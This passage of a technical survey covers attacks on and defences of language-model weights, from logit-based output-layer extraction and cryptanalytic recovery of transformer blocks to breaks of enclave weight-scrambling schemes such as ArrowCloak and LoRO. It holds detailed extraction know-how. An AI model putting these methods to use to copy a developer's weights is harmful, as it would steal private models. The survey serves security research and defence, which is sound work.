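For ada and babbage, the typical error in the recovered weights was below 0.0007 after correcting for G, compared with about 0.02 for random weights. Carlini and colleagues did not extract the last layers of the other three models, to protect the weights. They also deleted all the data from the attack.

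The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA it would be 32,000 × 4,096, or about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version it is about 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers below, because those layers are non-linear. They also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several changes, including forbidding customers to use biases and log-probabilities in the same query, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. They also tested disguising a model's width by adding random noise along extra directions in the last layer, which made GPT-2 Small appear to be 1,024 numbers wide instead of 768.

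According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), many leading interfaces, including Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models, still show the top 20 scores. Hiding the scores does not protect the output layer if customers can still add biases. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) recovered the complete output layer of a small pretrained model, up to the same kind of ambiguity, using only the tokens it chose. Carlini and colleagues had already shown that biases alone could reveal logits, but their method cost more. For an evaluator who needs scores but not biases, the obvious fix is to remove the bias option.

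### Activations: solving for a layer

Seeing activations can make the reconstruction much simpler. If an evaluator sees both the input X and the output Y of a linear layer, the equation Y = XW has only one unknown. An earlier example recovered the small grid W by choosing the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the evaluator doesn't need to choose them. Suppose it merely watches the layer turn (1, 2) into (5, −2) and (2, 1) into (7, −1). Calling the first column of W (p, q), it can write

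p + 2q = 5
2p + q = 7

and so p = 3 and q = 1. The second column follows in the same way from −2 and −1, and is (0, −1).

A layer with d inputs needs d independent observations. Stacked together, they give W = X⁻¹Y. With more observations than it needs, the evaluator can use least squares,

W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY,

which finds the grid that best fits all of them and averages out small errors. A language model applies the same layer to every token it reads, so one document of a few thousand tokens could supply enough observations for a layer 4,096 numbers wide. If the observed inputs happen to cover only some directions, the equations fix only what W does in those directions, but those are also the directions the model uses on such documents.

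This is why Casper and colleagues warned that the products of weights and activations may be enough to reconstruct the weights, and why SLIP hides the values that the trusted server sends to the device. Some secure-computation schemes shuffle the activations, which changes their order but not their values.

This argument works only if the evaluator has the values on both sides of a linear layer. A developer could instead release only the values between transformer blocks, each of which contains several linear layers with non-linear steps between them. The evaluator would then have to solve harder equations to recover the weights, though the newest attacks can solve them for small blocks.

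### Gradients: the weights of one unit at a time

The gradients that help an evaluator search for failures also expose weights. For a single linear output, y = 3x₁ + x₂, the gradient with respect to the input is (3, 1), which is the weights themselves. A network with a non-linear step gives them away in pieces. Take

f(x) = 2·max(0, x₁ + 3x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

At the input (2, 1) both units are active, and the gradient is (3, 5). At (1, 2) the second unit is off, and the gradient is (2, 6). The difference, (1, −1), is exactly the second unit's input weights. In larger networks the gradient also jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, and the jump contains that unit's weights, up to a scaling factor.

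In 2019 Milli and colleagues showed that anyone who can compute the gradients of a two-layer network of this type can build a nearly bit-for-bit equivalent copy, as Carlini and colleagues recount in their survey of earlier attacks. A year later Jagielski and colleagues pointed out that an adversary without access to gradients can approximate them by changing an input slightly and measuring how the output changes.

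That substitute works well on image classifiers, whose inputs are numbers. Someone typing to a language model can't change a word by a tiny amount, and Carlini and colleagues consider the substitute impractical for language models. Withholding gradients therefore protects a language model more than it protects an image classifier, unless the evaluator can feed numbers directly into the model's internal layers.

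In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) tried a mixture of methods on fully connected networks, which are simpler than transformers. Their extraction step used gradients, hidden activations and even some of the true weights. When the step that determines the units' signs had to work without those weights, it got more signs wrong, but the finished copy still agreed with the original on most predictions. Agreement on predictions is therefore weak evidence that someone has the right weights, though a copy with the wrong weights may still be a working substitute for the developer's model.

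### Recovering parameters from queries

Cryptographers have tried for years to recover an entire network exactly from its inputs and outputs. They can't recover the literal weights, because swapping internal units doesn't change the outputs, so they look for an equivalent network. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) defines this as a network that gives the same output on every input.

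In 2024 Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why exact attacks did not scale to commercial language models:

- the models take tokens as input, so an adversary can't make tiny changes;
- they use smoother non-linear steps than the ones the attacks relied on;
- they contain attention, normalisation and other parts that the attacks couldn't handle;
- they are orders of magnitude larger than any network extracted so far;
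- they return numbers of limited precision.

By then, attackers had recovered a plain network with 1.2 million parameters. In 2026 researchers began to remove the items on this list. Bhattamishra and colleagues showed in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) that queries can reveal the weights of attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. They called their setting somewhat simplified and saw no immediate implications. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) attacked the feed-forward layers of trained transformers only 64 numbers wide by querying the layers directly. Shi and Fu recovered gated feed-forward layers, also in isolation, in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026).

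Attackers usually assume they know the architecture. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops this assumption for plain networks. Whenever the attacker guesses too many units for a layer, the calculation produces a string of zeros that reveals the error. Keeping the architecture secret is therefore weak protection, at least for plain networks.

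The largest result on a complete transformer block dates from December 2026. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered a block with attention, normalisation and a feed-forward network, without separate access to any of these parts. The block was 256 numbers wide and had 1,049,088 parameters. In most number formats, the attack took 268,088 queries, about one for every four parameters. All 72 test runs, on blocks of five sizes, succeeded.

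Their attacker had more access than a customer does. It knew the architecture, could input any list of vectors up to a size limit, and received the block's full output vector for the last token. The weights were random rather than trained, and the block had no positional encoding, which tells a transformer the order of its tokens. In other work from November 2026, Lin and colleagues extracted several layers together, but only from small synthetic models that returned every final internal vector, computed at far higher precision than commercial models use.

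A frontier model is much larger than any of these. One terabyte holds 500 billion weights at two bytes each, nearly half a million times as many as the block that Zheng and colleagues recovered. A single block with the same proportions as theirs, but as wide as those in the largest LLaMA (8,192 numbers), would have about a billion weights, roughly a thousand times as many as theirs. Recovering the whole model would also require separating dozens of stacked blocks.

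But size is now a model's main protection against an evaluator with deep access. Of the five obstacles, Zheng and colleagues overcame the smoother non-linear steps, the extra parts and the limited precision, all within one small block. The need to enter inputs as tokens doesn't stop an evaluator with white-box access, who can see and change all activations and so could supply vectors directly to a block and read its output. The attack also needed fewer queries per parameter as the blocks grew, from about five on the smallest to about 0.25 on the largest. Nobody has shown that this trend continues at a thousand times the size or with trained weights, and it may not. Zheng and colleagues disclose that AI assistants contributed substantially to their derivations and code, so further attempts may come quickly.

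### Rounding, noise and query limits

Developers can try to weaken these attacks by making each output less exact. Rounding is the easiest method, since computers already do it. Zheng and colleagues tested it by running the target block in four number formats. In the two common 16-bit formats, the copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most 0.11% and 0.82%. The less exact format keeps only two or three significant digits, so most of that difference probably comes from the rounding itself. The attack worked despite such errors because it collected about 65 output numbers for every unknown weight.

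Rounding can create a leak. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so with exact arithmetic nobody could learn that constant from the tokens a model chooses. But computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so the effect of adding a bias to a logit depends on the logit's size. Chen and Gong used this to recover the constant. They needed at most 52 token queries to determine a pair of logits exactly, if they knew the logits' approximate range. On a 600-million-parameter Qwen model, an adaptive version of their method succeeded for all 128 test inputs in each of three widely used programs for running language models.

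Companies often round each weight to fit in 4 or 8 bits, and this might also help an attacker. Carlini and colleagues point out that of the infinitely many matrices WG that fit a model's logits, only one would consist entirely of properly rounded numbers. Finding that matrix is extremely hard in general, though it may be easier in particular cases.

Adding random noise makes the outputs even less precise, but an adversary can average it away. If each answer contains independent noise of typical size σ, the average of N answers contains noise of about σ/√N, so repeating a query 10,000 times reduces the noise a hundredfold. A developer can make repetition useless by always adding the same noise to the same query. The adversary can then send many different queries and fit the weights to all the answers, since the errors still tend to cancel. Carlini and colleagues accept that enough noise on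 the logits would stop their attack, though it would make the model somewhat less useful. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes a variant that alters the logits using techniques from watermarking, which hides a detectable pattern in a model's output.

Adding noise to a model's answers may suit an evaluation better than a commercial service. An evaluator measuring a fairness gap needs only one average, which can be estimated accurately from a thousand noisy answers, while an attacker has to recover millions of separate numbers from the same answers. This difference lasts only while the number of queries stays small, so noise gives little protection without a query limit.

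Query limits are hard to set and enforce on a public service. The attack on the last layer needs at least as many logits for each prompt as the model is wide. Carlini and colleagues considered a cap below that number, but a cap based on the true width would reveal the width. The developer would also have to count queries across all customers, because one attacker can open many accounts, as Anthropic has found. These problems mostly disappear with a single evaluator under contract.

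For such an evaluator, the developer can compare the number of values that leave the system with the number of unknown weights. The lie-detection probe of Goyal and colleagues used 256 values per hidden layer for each reply, or 768,000 per layer over 3,000 replies. A single 4,096 × 4,096 grid of weights has almost 17 million entries, so 768,000 values of similar precision couldn't determine even that one grid if the weights were otherwise unpredictable. Egress control in an evaluation pilot can apply the same count to everything that leaves the protected environment.

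A low ratio of released numbers to weights rules out exact recovery only if the adversary knows almost nothing about the model. Developers often start from a public model and change it only slightly, so an adversary who knows the starting point has far fewer unknowns. An adversary may also settle for an approximate copy, which a low ratio doesn't rule out.

### What differential privacy protects

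Differential privacy adds noise with a real mathematical guarantee, and RUSI's taskforce lists it among the controls for outside access. It is a property of a procedure M that uses random numbers, such as a training run. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, including one person's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. Someone who studies the trained model can therefore learn very little about whether that record was in the training data.

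Differential privacy protects training records, and in this case the weights are the result that M releases. A developer could train a model with differential privacy and then publish every weight without breaking the guarantee. Refael and colleagues similarly say that work on private machine learning, including differential privacy, concentrates on protecting users' data or training data rather than the model's weights.

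One could apply the same formula to the weights by requiring that the probabilities of the model's answers barely change when a single weight changes. An adversary would then learn little about any one weight. But differential privacy is designed to let people learn patterns that many records share, so here an adversary could still learn what many weights do together, which is almost all that's needed to build a surrogate model.

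## Scrambling the weights by permutation, scaling and partial masks

An enclave in a computer's main processor can hide a model from the computer's owner, but it is slow at large matrix multiplications. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) puts the slowdown at up to 50 times when a whole model runs inside one. Graphics chips (GPUs) multiply far faster. Some recent GPUs have their own enclaves, which a later section covers, but on most machines the owner can read everything the GPU holds. Weight scrambling lets the enclave use such a GPU without trusting it. The developer alters the weights before they reach the GPU, and the enclave keeps a small secret that it uses to correct the GPU's results.

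These schemes are mostly meant to protect models that run on phones, cars and other customer devices. An evaluator that runs a developer's model on its own machines, so that the developer can't see its tests, would be in the same position as those customers. An evaluator that only sends queries over a network never receives the weights in any form, so scrambling them makes no difference.

### How the enclave corrects the GPU's results

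In a transformer, multiplying by the weights takes about 66% of the arithmetic, and attention's products between tokens take another 25%, according to *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025). The remaining steps, such as normalisation and the non-linear functions, take less than 8%. Usually, the GPU does both kinds of multiplication and the enclave does the rest. At each linear layer, the GPU multiplies the input X by the altered weights W′, and the enclave converts the result into XW. Many schemes also hide X from the GPU with random noise, as the next section explains.

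Take the small grid W from earlier, with rows (3, 0) and (1, −1), which turns the input (1, 2) into (5, −2). Suppose the developer doubles the first column, triples the second and swaps them. The GPU now holds the rows (0, 6) and (−3, 2), and computes

(1·0 + 2·(−3), 1·6 + 2·2) = (−6, 10).

The enclave swaps the two numbers back, divides them by 2 and 3, and gets (5, −2). In a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, this correction takes 768 divisions per token, while the full matrix product takes 589,824 multiplications.

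The correction has to take little computation, because otherwise the enclave might as well do the whole job itself. This rules out the most obvious way to hide the weights, adding a separate random number to each one, because the enclave would have to multiply X by a grid of random numbers as large as W to remove the effect of that noise. Some designers avoid this multiplication by preparing the noise and its correction in advance, but Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) found weaknesses in this shortcut too (*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*). The schemes in this section instead alter the weights in a regular way that takes little computation to undo, and the attacks exploit that regularity.

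### Four operations

Zhou and colleagues examined seven published schemes and found that all of them alter the weights with some selection from four operations:

- column permutation (Π) puts the columns of W in a secret order;
- column scaling (D) multiplies each column by a secret number;
- a sparse mask (S) adds secret numbers to a few entries of W and leaves the others alone;
- a low-rank mask (L) can change every entry, but builds all the changes from a few secret columns.

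The rank of a low-rank mask is the number of secret columns it uses. With rank one, the developer adds a different multiple of a single secret column v to each column of W. For example, if v is (1, 1) and the multiples are 4 and −2, the GPU holds the rows (7, −2) and (5, −3), and turns (1, 2) into (17, −8). The enclave multiplies the input by v once, which gives 3, then subtracts 4·3 from the first number and −2·3 from the second to get (5, −2) again.

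| Scheme | Operations | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude (2022) | Sparse mask | Protects the largest 1% or so of the weights |
| NNSplitter (2023) | Sparse mask | Alters about 0.002% of the weights and keeps their true values in the enclave |
| Soter (2022) | Scaling | Changes its secret factors regularly; also keeps a fifth of the layers entirely in the enclave |
| TSQP (2025) | Scaling | First trains the model to look less like its public base |
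| TransLinkGuard (2024) | Permutation | Uses a different order in each layer |
| LoRO (2025) | Low-rank mask | Changes the mask regularly |
| ArrowCloak (2025) | Low-rank mask, scaling and permutation | Uses a mask of rank one and changes its secrets regularly |

A designer might hope to gain security by piling these operations on top of one another. Zhou and colleagues proved that however many of them a scheme applies, and in whatever order, the result always has the form

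W′ = (W + S + L)DΠ.

The proof mostly checks how the operations combine. Two successive scalings amount to one scaling, and two permutations to one permutation. Permuting and then scaling gives the same result as scaling by suitably rearranged factors and then permuting. A low-rank mask stays low-rank when its columns are scaled or reordered, and the sum of two such masks has rank at most the sum of their ranks. Extra rounds therefore change the secret numbers but add no new kind of protection. An attack that works against the general form should work against every scheme in the table, except on weights that a scheme never gives to the GPU.

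### What the operations leave visible

A column of weights has a length and a direction, like an arrow. The column (3, 4) has length 5. Doubling it gives (6, 8), which is twice as long but has the same direction, since the second number is still four thirds of the first. Permutation moves the column to another place in the grid without changing its direction.

The direction is useful to an adversary because many companies build their models by fine-tuning a public one. Suppose the public model has the columns (3.1, 3.9) and (4, −3), and fine-tuning has moved the first of these to (3, 4). The usual measure of how closely two columns a and b point the same way is

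cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Between the scrambled column (6, 8) and (3.1, 3.9) it is 0.9996, and between (6, 8) and (4, −3) it is 0. The scrambled column's origin is obvious, although its place and length have both changed.

The contrast is about as sharp in real models, because fine-tuning barely changes the columns' directions. Wang and colleagues measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) on three models. The average distance between a fine-tuned column and its public original was 0.0006, compared with 0.80 for the next-closest public column and 0.995 for a random one.

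A sparse mask leaves nearly all the weights exposed. In a model with 110 million weights, NNSplitter would alter about 2,200. These few changes ruin the model's answers. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, average accuracy fell from 91% to 40% when someone simply trained the altered model a little further. But the changes barely change the direction of most columns, so the altered model still reveals almost everything about the original.

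Low-rank masks are less safe than they look, because they can change every number but shift the columns in only a few directions. For example, if a column is (3, 4, 1) and the mask uses the secret column (0, 0, 1), the mask can change the third number by any amount but leaves the 3 and the 4 as they were. A realistic secret column lies at an angle to the axes, so all the numbers change, but someone who switches to the right set of rotated axes will still find most of the numbers unchanged. If the columns have 768 numbers and the mask has rank two, the mask adds no noise in 766 of the 768 independent directions.

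### Early schemes for splitting a model

By 2023 researchers had published more than a dozen schemes for dividing a model between an enclave and a less trusted processor. Many of them left some of the weights on the GPU without any scrambling, on the assumption that this part revealed little by itself. Zhang and colleagues sorted ten schemes into five groups and attacked one from each:

- DarkneTZ kept the last layer in the enclave;
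- Serdab kept the first four layers;
- Magnitude kept the largest 1% of the weights;
- Soter kept a random fifth of the layers and scaled the others;
- ShadowNet kept only the non-linear steps and scrambled all the other layers.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the adversary owned the device and knew a public model of the same type. It could also query the protected model for labels, up to 1% of the size of the training set. They compared each surrogate model with a black-box baseline, in which the same adversary trained the public model on those labels without seeing the exposed weights. Designers of split schemes accept that they can't stop this black-box attack, and aim to ensure that the exposed weights give the adversary no further advantage.

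None of the five schemes achieved this. A ResNet18 image classifier, trained to sort small pictures into ten categories, was right 95.9% of the time. The surrogates reached 87.6% to 93.9%, depending on the scheme, compared with 19.9% for the black-box baseline. The adversary recovered 95% of ShadowNet's scrambled weights. Results varied more for AlexNet, an older classifier. On one dataset, Soter held the surrogate to 38% and ShadowNet held it to 36%, compared with 77% for the unprotected model. The exposed weights also leaked information about the training data. When ShadowNet protected a ResNet18, an adversary could tell in 84% of cases whether a picture had been in the training set, compared with 50% by guessing.

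Moving more of the model into the enclave helped, but nobody could predict how much was enough. When the enclave kept the last layers of AlexNet, bringing the attack down to the baseline required it to do 39% of the arithmetic on two datasets and all of it on the other two.

Zhang and colleagues blamed developers' practice of training the whole model on private data before deciding which part to protect. By then, private information had spread through all the weights. In their alternative, TEESlice, the developer puts an unchanged public model on the GPU and trains small private additions that never leave the enclave. Surrogates of these models were on average 1.23 times as accurate as the baseline, compared with 3.76 to 4.28 times for the five older schemes.

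The equivalent for language models is for the enclave to hold the adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains on private data. *AegisGuard*, a 2025 scheme, reports that this is too slow because the enclave and GPU must communicate constantly, so it moves the less sensitive adapters back to the GPU. This again requires deciding which private weights are safe to expose. Neither approach helps much if a company's entire model is private, because there is no public part to give to the GPU.

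### ArrowMatch and ArrowCloak

Wang and colleagues were the first to show that the visible direction of the columns undermines a class of scrambling schemes. Their attack, ArrowMatch, assumed much the same adversary as the 2023 study. They tested it against Soter, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, ShadowNet and a fifth scheme, Tempo. The models were the older language models BERT and GPT-2, the latter in two sizes, and the image classifier ViT.

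ArrowMatch recovered the original position of at least 99.9% of the columns, and their lengths with over 98% accuracy. The largest model was GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion weights. Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned it to classify sentences as positive or negative. The fine-tuned model scored 94.95%, the surrogates between 94.7% and 95.2%, and the black-box baseline 67%.

Designers had often tested their schemes by training a surrogate directly from the scrambled weights. Wang and colleagues repeated this test and got surrogates that were hardly better than guessing, and worse than ones trained from the public model. Scrambled weights are therefore a very poor starting point for training, but an attacker who unscrambles them first avoids this problem.

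TSQP added a training penalty for similarity to the public model, which helped a little. On one three-way language task, the surrogate of a small GPT-2 reached 73% accuracy, compared with 81% for the original. A stronger penalty would have made the protected model less accurate, because fine-tuning works by reusing what the public model already learned.

Five months after Wang and colleagues presented ArrowMatch, *MirageNet* (2026) still listed Soter and ShadowNet among schemes whose adversaries "must resort to black-box model extraction attacks".

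Wang and colleagues proposed a remedy, ArrowCloak, in the same paper. It adds a rank-one mask to the scaling and permutation. Before the columns are permuted, the mask adds a different multiple of a secret column v to each one, which changes their directions by different amounts. The secret column is a weighted sum of the model's own columns. The scrambled columns were almost as far from their public originals as random columns would be, and the average accuracy of ArrowMatch's surrogates fell to 60%, only 1.10 times the black-box baseline.

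The scheme was also reasonably fast. On a desktop computer with an Intel enclave, GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds per input with ArrowCloak and 23.3 seconds when it ran entirely inside the enclave. It took 4.3 seconds when it was split without scrambling the weights.

### The claim that ArrowCloak was as hard as LWE

ArrowCloak came with an argument that breaking it would mean solving learning with errors (LWE). Call the unknown grid that undoes the scrambling U, and the small difference that fine-tuning made E. Then

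public weights = W′U + E,

which looks like an LWE equation with U as the secret and E as the errors. Wang and colleagues checked that the numbers in E followed a bell curve and were spread widely enough.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) identifies several flaws in this argument. The most basic is that the argument runs in the wrong direction. A proof based on LWE has to show that any successful attack could be used to solve LWE, and writing ArrowCloak in the notation of LWE doesn't show this. A problem can have the form of LWE without being hard, since LWE equations with every error equal to zero also have that form and are easy to solve.

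The arithmetic also fails. To get whole numbers, Wang and colleagues multiply each grid by a large factor Δ and round the result. This scales the product W′U by Δ² but the other terms only by Δ, so the equation no longer holds. LWE also requires the known grid to be random and independent of the errors, but in ArrowCloak both W′ and E come from the same private weights. Liu and colleagues credit Chiang and colleagues with pointing out a flaw in the LWE argument in July 2026.

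A scheme can be secure even if its proof is broken, so Liu and colleagues then attacked ArrowCloak itself. Their adversary was weaker than the one in the ArrowMatch tests. It had the scrambled weights and the exact public model the developer had started from, but it made no queries and had no labelled data.

Liu and colleagues exploited a weakness that ArrowCloak had introduced. The mask hides each column's direction by adding a multiple of the same vector v to every column. Because v is a sum of many columns, it is usually much larger than any one of them, and it dominates the scrambled grid as a whole. In the three models where they measured this, they estimated the direction of v to within 0.032 degrees in every layer.

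The attack recovered the positions of at least 99.92% of the columns in each of six combinations of model and task. The rebuilt BERT gave the same answer as the original on 99.5% of test sentences, GPT-2 on 97.9%, and ViT on 94.4% of test images. The rebuilt version of a model that outlines polyps in medical images matched the original on 98.35% of its output. The attack on BERT took 11.5 seconds on a single machine.

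Liu and colleagues don't report a black-box baseline. On the same three classification tasks, Wang and colleagues had measured baselines of 55% for BERT, 49% for GPT-2 and 44% for ViT. The rebuilt models scored 91% to 92%.

All 73 protected layers of BERT met the conditions on E, but Liu and colleagues still recovered every column's position with the attack. They then built an artificial ViT whose E followed a bell curve by design, and recovered 99.9% of the positions.

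### More masking costs more enclave time

An obvious repair is to use more secret columns. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT, masking its 768-dimensional columns with up to 512 secret columns. The last column of the table compares the arithmetic for the enclave's correction with the arithmetic for doing all the protected multiplications in the enclave.

| Rank of the mask | Column positions recovered | Answers that match the original | Enclave arithmetic for the correction |
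|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.1% | 100% |

No rank in the table keeps both the enclave's work low and the model safe. At rank 64, the enclave already did an eighth of the full work, and the adversary still got a nearly faithful copy. At rank 512, the adversary's rebuilt model did no better than random guessing on a task with two possible answers, but the GPU no longer saved the enclave any work.

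Wang, Guan and colleagues describe a similar dilemma in *SLIM*, a 2026 conference paper on a newer scheme. They write that schemes with security guarantees lose a lot of time to exchanges with the enclave, while efficient schemes are insecure.

### An attack on the general form

In September 2026, a month after the attack on ArrowCloak, Zhou and colleagues published Collapse, an attack on all four operations at once. They tested it on five of the published schemes and on the full combination (W + S + L)DΠ. The models were BERT, ViT and two sizes of the newer language model Qwen2.5, the larger of which has 1.54 billion weights. The adversary was the semi-honest device owner described earlier.

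One of the five schemes was LoRO, which Xiong, Sun and colleagues presented in *LoRO* (2025) to address weaknesses in earlier designs. They reported that surrogates reached only 0.94 times the baseline accuracy, and that the scheme slowed the model by a factor of 1.49, compared with 112 for running everything in the enclave. The Collapse attack on the larger Qwen model under LoRO produced a surrogate with 89.3% accuracy on a three-way language task, compared with 91.4% for the unprotected model and 72.4% for the baseline.

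Combining all the operations protected the weights hardly any better than using them separately. On BERT, Collapse recovered the order of all the columns and about 99% of the positions that the sparse mask had altered. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a combination of operations is no easier to break than any one of them, but this guarantees little protection when each operation can be broken on its own.

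The table below averages the classification results in each of the four papers. A range covers the different schemes that the paper attacked.

| Attack | What the adversary needed besides the exposed weights and a public model | Surrogate's accuracy | Unprotected model | Black-box baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | Under 1% of training data | 73–79% | 84% | 24% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 (ArrowMatch) | Under 1% of training data | 87–89% | 90% | 55% |
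| Liu and colleagues, August 2026 | Nothing | 91% | 92% | Not reported |
| Zhou and colleagues, September 2026 (Collapse) | At most 1% of training data; several scrambled versions of the weights | 90–91% | 91% | 63% |

The last row has several versions because many schemes change their secrets regularly, so that an adversary can't build up knowledge about any one set. But the underlying weights stay the same, and each new version hides a slightly different part of them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing the secrets more often can make the weights easier to recover.

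Partial masks leak a little information each time, and the leaks add up. This wouldn't happen with complete masking. In the earlier example of a weight split between two hosts, the developer could draw a fresh random digit every day, and host B would learn nothing from a year's worth of shares.

### How far the attacks reach

The largest language model in any of these tests had about 1.5 billion weights, hundreds of times fewer than a frontier model. Size was the main obstacle for the attacks in the previous section, which had to infer every weight from the model's outputs. It matters less here because the GPU's owner already holds a full-sized altered copy. Liu and colleagues' analysis even suggests that, under stated conditions, the shared mask becomes easier to locate as layers get wider. Their attack's running time grows with roughly the cube of the width, so a layer ten times as wide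 would take about a thousand times as long. Cryptographers would consider this slow growth, because they want each small increase in key length to multiply the adversary's work.

The attacks' need for a public base model is a more serious limit. Liu and colleagues repeated their attack on GPT-2 using the wrong base, a separately trained model with the same architecture. They recovered 0.09% of the column positions, and the rebuilt model was right 52% of the time on a task with two possible answers. A frontier developer usually trains its own base model and keeps it private, so none of the four attacks, as published, applies to its models. Wang and colleagues accept that even the simpler schemes may be adequate for models trained from scratch.

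Keeping the base model private might help protect the weights, but none of the four papers tested this, and no proof covers it. Liu and colleagues estimated the shared mask from the scrambled weights alone, so at least part of the leak doesn't depend on a public base. A private base can also become public later if it leaks or the developer releases it.

The accuracy figures also have limits. Most come from narrow classification tasks, and a surrogate that classifies sentences as well as the original might not write text as well as the original does. Liu and colleagues also rebuilt two image generators, whose pictures scored 0.61 and 0.85 for similarity to the originals' pictures on a standard structural scale where identical pictures score 1. Zhou and colleagues ran most of their tests only once per setting.

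There is even less evidence for the newest defence, Zhou and colleagues' own stronger scheme. It blends both columns and rows, so that each one the GPU receives is a mixture of two originals. It takes about as long to run as ArrowCloak. Against Collapse, surrogates averaged 62%, the same as the black-box baseline, although individual results ranged from 0.78 to 1.31 times the baseline. Collapse was the only attack tested and was not adapted to the scheme, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim universal security.

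They are right to be cautious, because ArrowCloak also kept surrogates close to the baseline against the one attack its designers had in mind, and it was broken after a year. Anyone who stored an ArrowCloak-protected copy in 2025 and knew its public base model could have unscrambled it in August 2026.

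## Hiding weights behind random noise

The schemes in the previous section changed the weights in a few regular ways, and the attacks exploited the properties that stayed the same. Adding a separate random number to every value preserves none of those properties. A short proof shows that one form of this method hides the values completely. But removing the noise takes a lot of computation, and the shortcuts designers use to reduce it can invalidate the proof.

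### A mask that fits every weight

Suppose a secret weight is 7 and all arithmetic wraps round at the prime number 11, so that 10 + 1 = 0. The developer picks a mask at random from 0 to 10, say 9, and adds it to the weight. The sum, 16, wraps round to 5, and the developer releases 5.

An outsider who sees the 5 can compare it with every possible weight. A weight of 0 fits if the mask was 5, a weight of 1 fits if it was 4, and so on up to a weight of 10, which fits a mask of 6. Each weight needs exactly one mask, and all eleven masks were equally likely, so the 5 gives the outsider no reason to favour any weight. For any prime p, uniformly random mask r, weight w and released number c,

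Pr[w + r = c (mod p)] = 1/p.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on w, which completes the proof. The earlier split of a weight between two hosts worked the same way.

Cryptographers call this a one-time pad, and the mask must be used only once. If the developer hides a second weight, 2, behind the same 9, the released number is 0. The two released numbers then differ by 5, as the two weights do.

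Real weights are fractions, so a computer has to turn them into whole numbers first. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) multiplies each value by 256 and rounds it, so 0.37 becomes 95. It uses p = 2^24 − 3, about 16.8 million, to keep genuine results from wrapping round. Its image classifiers lost less than 0.5% in accuracy. Like most practical systems, it would lose its guarantee if someone could tell the masks from true randomness, because it produces them with a pseudorandom generator from a short secret seed.

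Bell-curve (Gaussian) noise on ordinary real numbers protects less, because small amounts of noise are more likely than large ones. Suppose an outsider knows that a weight is either −1 or 1, and the developer adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the result is 2.5, the noise was either 3.5 or 1.5, and the bell curve makes 1.5 about 148 times as likely. With noise a hundred times larger, a result of 250 would still favour the weight 1, but only by a factor of 1.05. However, such large noise leaves the computer fewer digits for the weight. These clues also add up if the developer masks the same weight repeatedly. Fresh masks modulo 11 don't have this problem. Zhou and colleagues say that adding Gaussian noise to every weight gives "strong security", but they don't prove it.

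### The cost of removing a mask

Adding a full grid of masks R to the weights W saves the enclave no computation. To remove the masks' effect, the enclave has to subtract XR, which takes as much work to compute as XW. It can't compute XR in advance because X depends on the user's input.

Tramèr and Boneh put the mask on the input instead. The enclave sends x + r, the GPU returns

(x + r)W = xW + rW,

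and the enclave subtracts rW. Computing rW is also a full-sized multiplication, but it doesn't involve x, so the enclave can do it beforehand. Take the small grid W from earlier, with rows (3, 0) and (1, −1), the input (1, 2) and the mask (4, 8), again wrapping round at 11. The enclave computes rW = (20, −8) in advance, which wraps round to (9, 3). When the input arrives, it sends (5, 10) to the GPU and gets back (25, −10), or (3, 1). Subtracting (9, 3) leaves (−6, −2), or (5, 9), where 9 stands for −2. The correct answer was (5, −2).

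Slalom uses each mask only once and stores the prepared values of rW in encrypted form, in ordinary memory or on disk. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests on image classifiers, it was 4 to 11 times as fast as running everything in the enclave. *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2019) found Slalom about 10 times slower than an unprotected GPU, largely because the enclave has to mask and unmask the values at every layer.

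Computing rW in advance doesn't reduce the enclave's total work. Tramèr and Boneh suggest it for users who send data at irregular intervals and need quick answers. A language model in heavy use leaves the enclave little idle time to do this work.

Slalom also protects only the user's input, because the GPU holds W unmasked. Masking inputs can still help protect weights, since an adversary who can read a linear layer's inputs and outputs can solve for its weights. TransLinkGuard and SLIP therefore combine masked activations with a second measure that hides the weights.

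### TransLinkGuard and the fixed store of noise

The second measure in *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) is permutation, which puts the rows of each weight grid in a secret order. The GPU gets correct results only if the input's numbers arrive in the same order, so the enclave rearranges them between layers. Anyone who saw the numbers before and after this step could work out the order, so the enclave also adds a mask.

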